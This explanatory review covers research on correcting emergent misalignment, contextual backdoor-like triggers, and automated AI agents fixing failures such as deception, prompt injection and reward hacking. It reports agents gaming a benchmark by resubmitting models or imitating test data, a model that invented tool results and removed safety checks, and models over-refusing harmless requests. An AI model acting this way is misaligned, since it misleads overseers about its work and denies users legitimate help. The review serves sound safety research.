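Wang and colleagues then took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 training steps with four examples each, the copy trained on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The copy trained on health advice did so 0.5% of the time. The researchers give the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, although 35 steps of four would be 140. All three figures are far below the 6,000 examples that made the model misaligned.

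Good data removed most of the broad misalignment even when it did not match the original fault. Matching mattered more for correcting the fault itself, because the copy trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the copy trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues also tested a wider range of misbehaviour. Every kind decreased, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

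GPT-4o had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the good examples may have restored its earlier behaviour. A fault that a model has always had could take much more data to correct. Wang and colleagues caution that their result applies only to this type of misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the correction can also leave some misalignment that ordinary tests miss. They trained misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers told the models to format their answers as Python code, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

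That remainder is small, but mixing good and bad data from the start left far more misalignment. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests and 22.3% of the time when given the coding instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

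Even when trained on the teaching control dataset, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time if the question came with a similar statement about preparing a class. The effect barely appeared in GPT-4o.

Developers who correct a model therefore need to test it with prompts that resemble the original bad data, as well as with unrelated questions. After a real incident, such prompts should keep the wording, format and tools from the transcript but change the topic.

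### Ten failures corrected by AI agents

Researchers deliberately created the misalignment in these experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) instead worked on failures that small open models already had, and assigned the corrective work to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8.

The ten failures were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
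- deception under pressure
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support
- concealing uncertainty
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick, known as jailbreaks
- following instructions hidden in documents or other data, known as prompt injection
- seeking power
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants

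Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short description of a training method and submitted the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned. The rules banned them from training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

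Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the training had closed:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of √(0.80 × 0.05), or 20%. A method scores zero unless it improves results on every benchmark.

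The best methods closed more than 80% of the gap for deception but only about 26% for sycophancy. The best deception method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything. Luo and colleagues' street scenes with and without a pedestrian served the same purpose. Most of the agents' methods also included steps to protect existing abilities, often by replaying ordinary instructions.

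The gains carried over to other tests. On a held-out benchmark, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues found that the methods also helped models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a further test, another AI model wrote new conversations meant to provoke each failure and rated the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The corrected models did better for almost every failure and conversation length.

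These conversations are the better test because the researchers did not use them to choose the methods. In three-turn conversations, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7. The methods closed more than 80% of the gap on the deception benchmarks but did not remove most of the deception in new conversations, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

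Using several benchmarks was essential. When one team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers had proposed methods. But the agents, unlike the researchers, could revise their methods many times after seeing scores. The result mainly shows that agents can easily search through many corrections.

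Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in ten cases it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns more broadly that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Public benchmarks reduce this danger for known failures, but they can't reveal failures that nobody has measured.

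### What the corrections cost

Chen and colleagues checked three general abilities with 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 tests of whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method if any ability fell by more than chance would plausibly explain. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the accepted methods worked "without degrading capabilities", but the detailed results are less favourable.

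Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten failures, and mathematics scores did so for seven. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, because the check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. But if the corrections had no effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times:

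0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

The true probability is somewhat higher, because several methods started from the same model and all used the same questions. Even so, the pattern suggests a real drawback. The correction itself may cause part of it, because a model that learns to ignore manipulative additions to a prompt may also ignore a legitimate request to answer in three sentences.

The other common side effect is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace it to harmless cues in the harmful requests used for training. For instance, a model trained to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" may associate the word "kill" with refusal and decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a small model became more likely to refuse even ordinary prompts early in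 safety training, while its general ability did not decline, so a test of knowledge or mathematics would not have revealed the problem.

Over-refusal also makes safety scores misleading. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, the methods rejected for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods. In the worst case across these jailbreak experiments, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

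Chen and colleagues tested whether correcting one failure worsened others by giving agents a week to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in two larger models. Of the 340 scored versions of the smaller model, which has 32 billion weights, 116 improved on all ten. When a version got worse on one, the decline was nearly always small. The measured failures therefore showed little sign of the seesaw problem that Henry Liu describes in driving.

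Instead, the main obstacle was that versions refused too many harmless requests, as did 69 of the 73 that the researchers rejected. The best rejected version scored 48.0 and failed only for this reason. The best accepted version scored 21.6, roughly what a model would score if it closed a fifth of the gap on every failure.

Safety training does not always increase over-refusal. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tests a method that spreads safety behaviour more widely through a network. With this method, over-refusal rose slightly in one model and stayed the same or fell slightly in the others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

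The same training can also correct one fault and strengthen another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that teach a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts. They applied these methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. Depending on the method, only 12 to 42% of runs improved the sycophantic models. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that appear only some of the time and reinforces stable ones.

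### Errors in the corrective data

Good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training on good answers in some safety categories also improved a model's behaviour in categories left out of training. Paul Röttger, an Oxford researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, argues that well-intentioned training rarely causes emergent misalignment. He cites Betley and colleagues' experiments, in which training on secure code and other harmless data practically never had this effect.

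Wang and colleagues tested how many mistakes it takes to do harm by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varying the share that were wrong. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The effect of a few stray errors would not have shown up in this test. But Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, if the prompt resembled the bad examples.

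A dataset is most likely to contain a large share of bad examples when the errors have a common cause. For example, a language model used to label a company's corrective examples may mislabel thousands of them in the same way if it misinterprets the rule. A flawed scoring rule can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in one subject, it too became broadly misaligned.

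Good training data can also worsen a model that already has a fault. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions, sometimes recommending suicide to people who had asked for help with ordinary problems. Further training on harmless answers written by people as much as tripled this rate. Wang and colleagues do not know whether this happens in other models.

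The evidence that narrow training can improve behaviour broadly is stronger when the starting model mostly behaves well and people have checked the corrective data. Under those conditions, a few hundred good examples can improve behaviour well beyond the subject they cover. Broad harm is more of a concern when the data comes from an unchecked automatic process, or when developers test only the fault they meant to correct.

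Internal features may reveal some mistakes earlier than a misalignment test does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The feature also became more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the same misalignment test, but it was more likely than before to invent results from tools it did not have and to remove safety checks on its own work.
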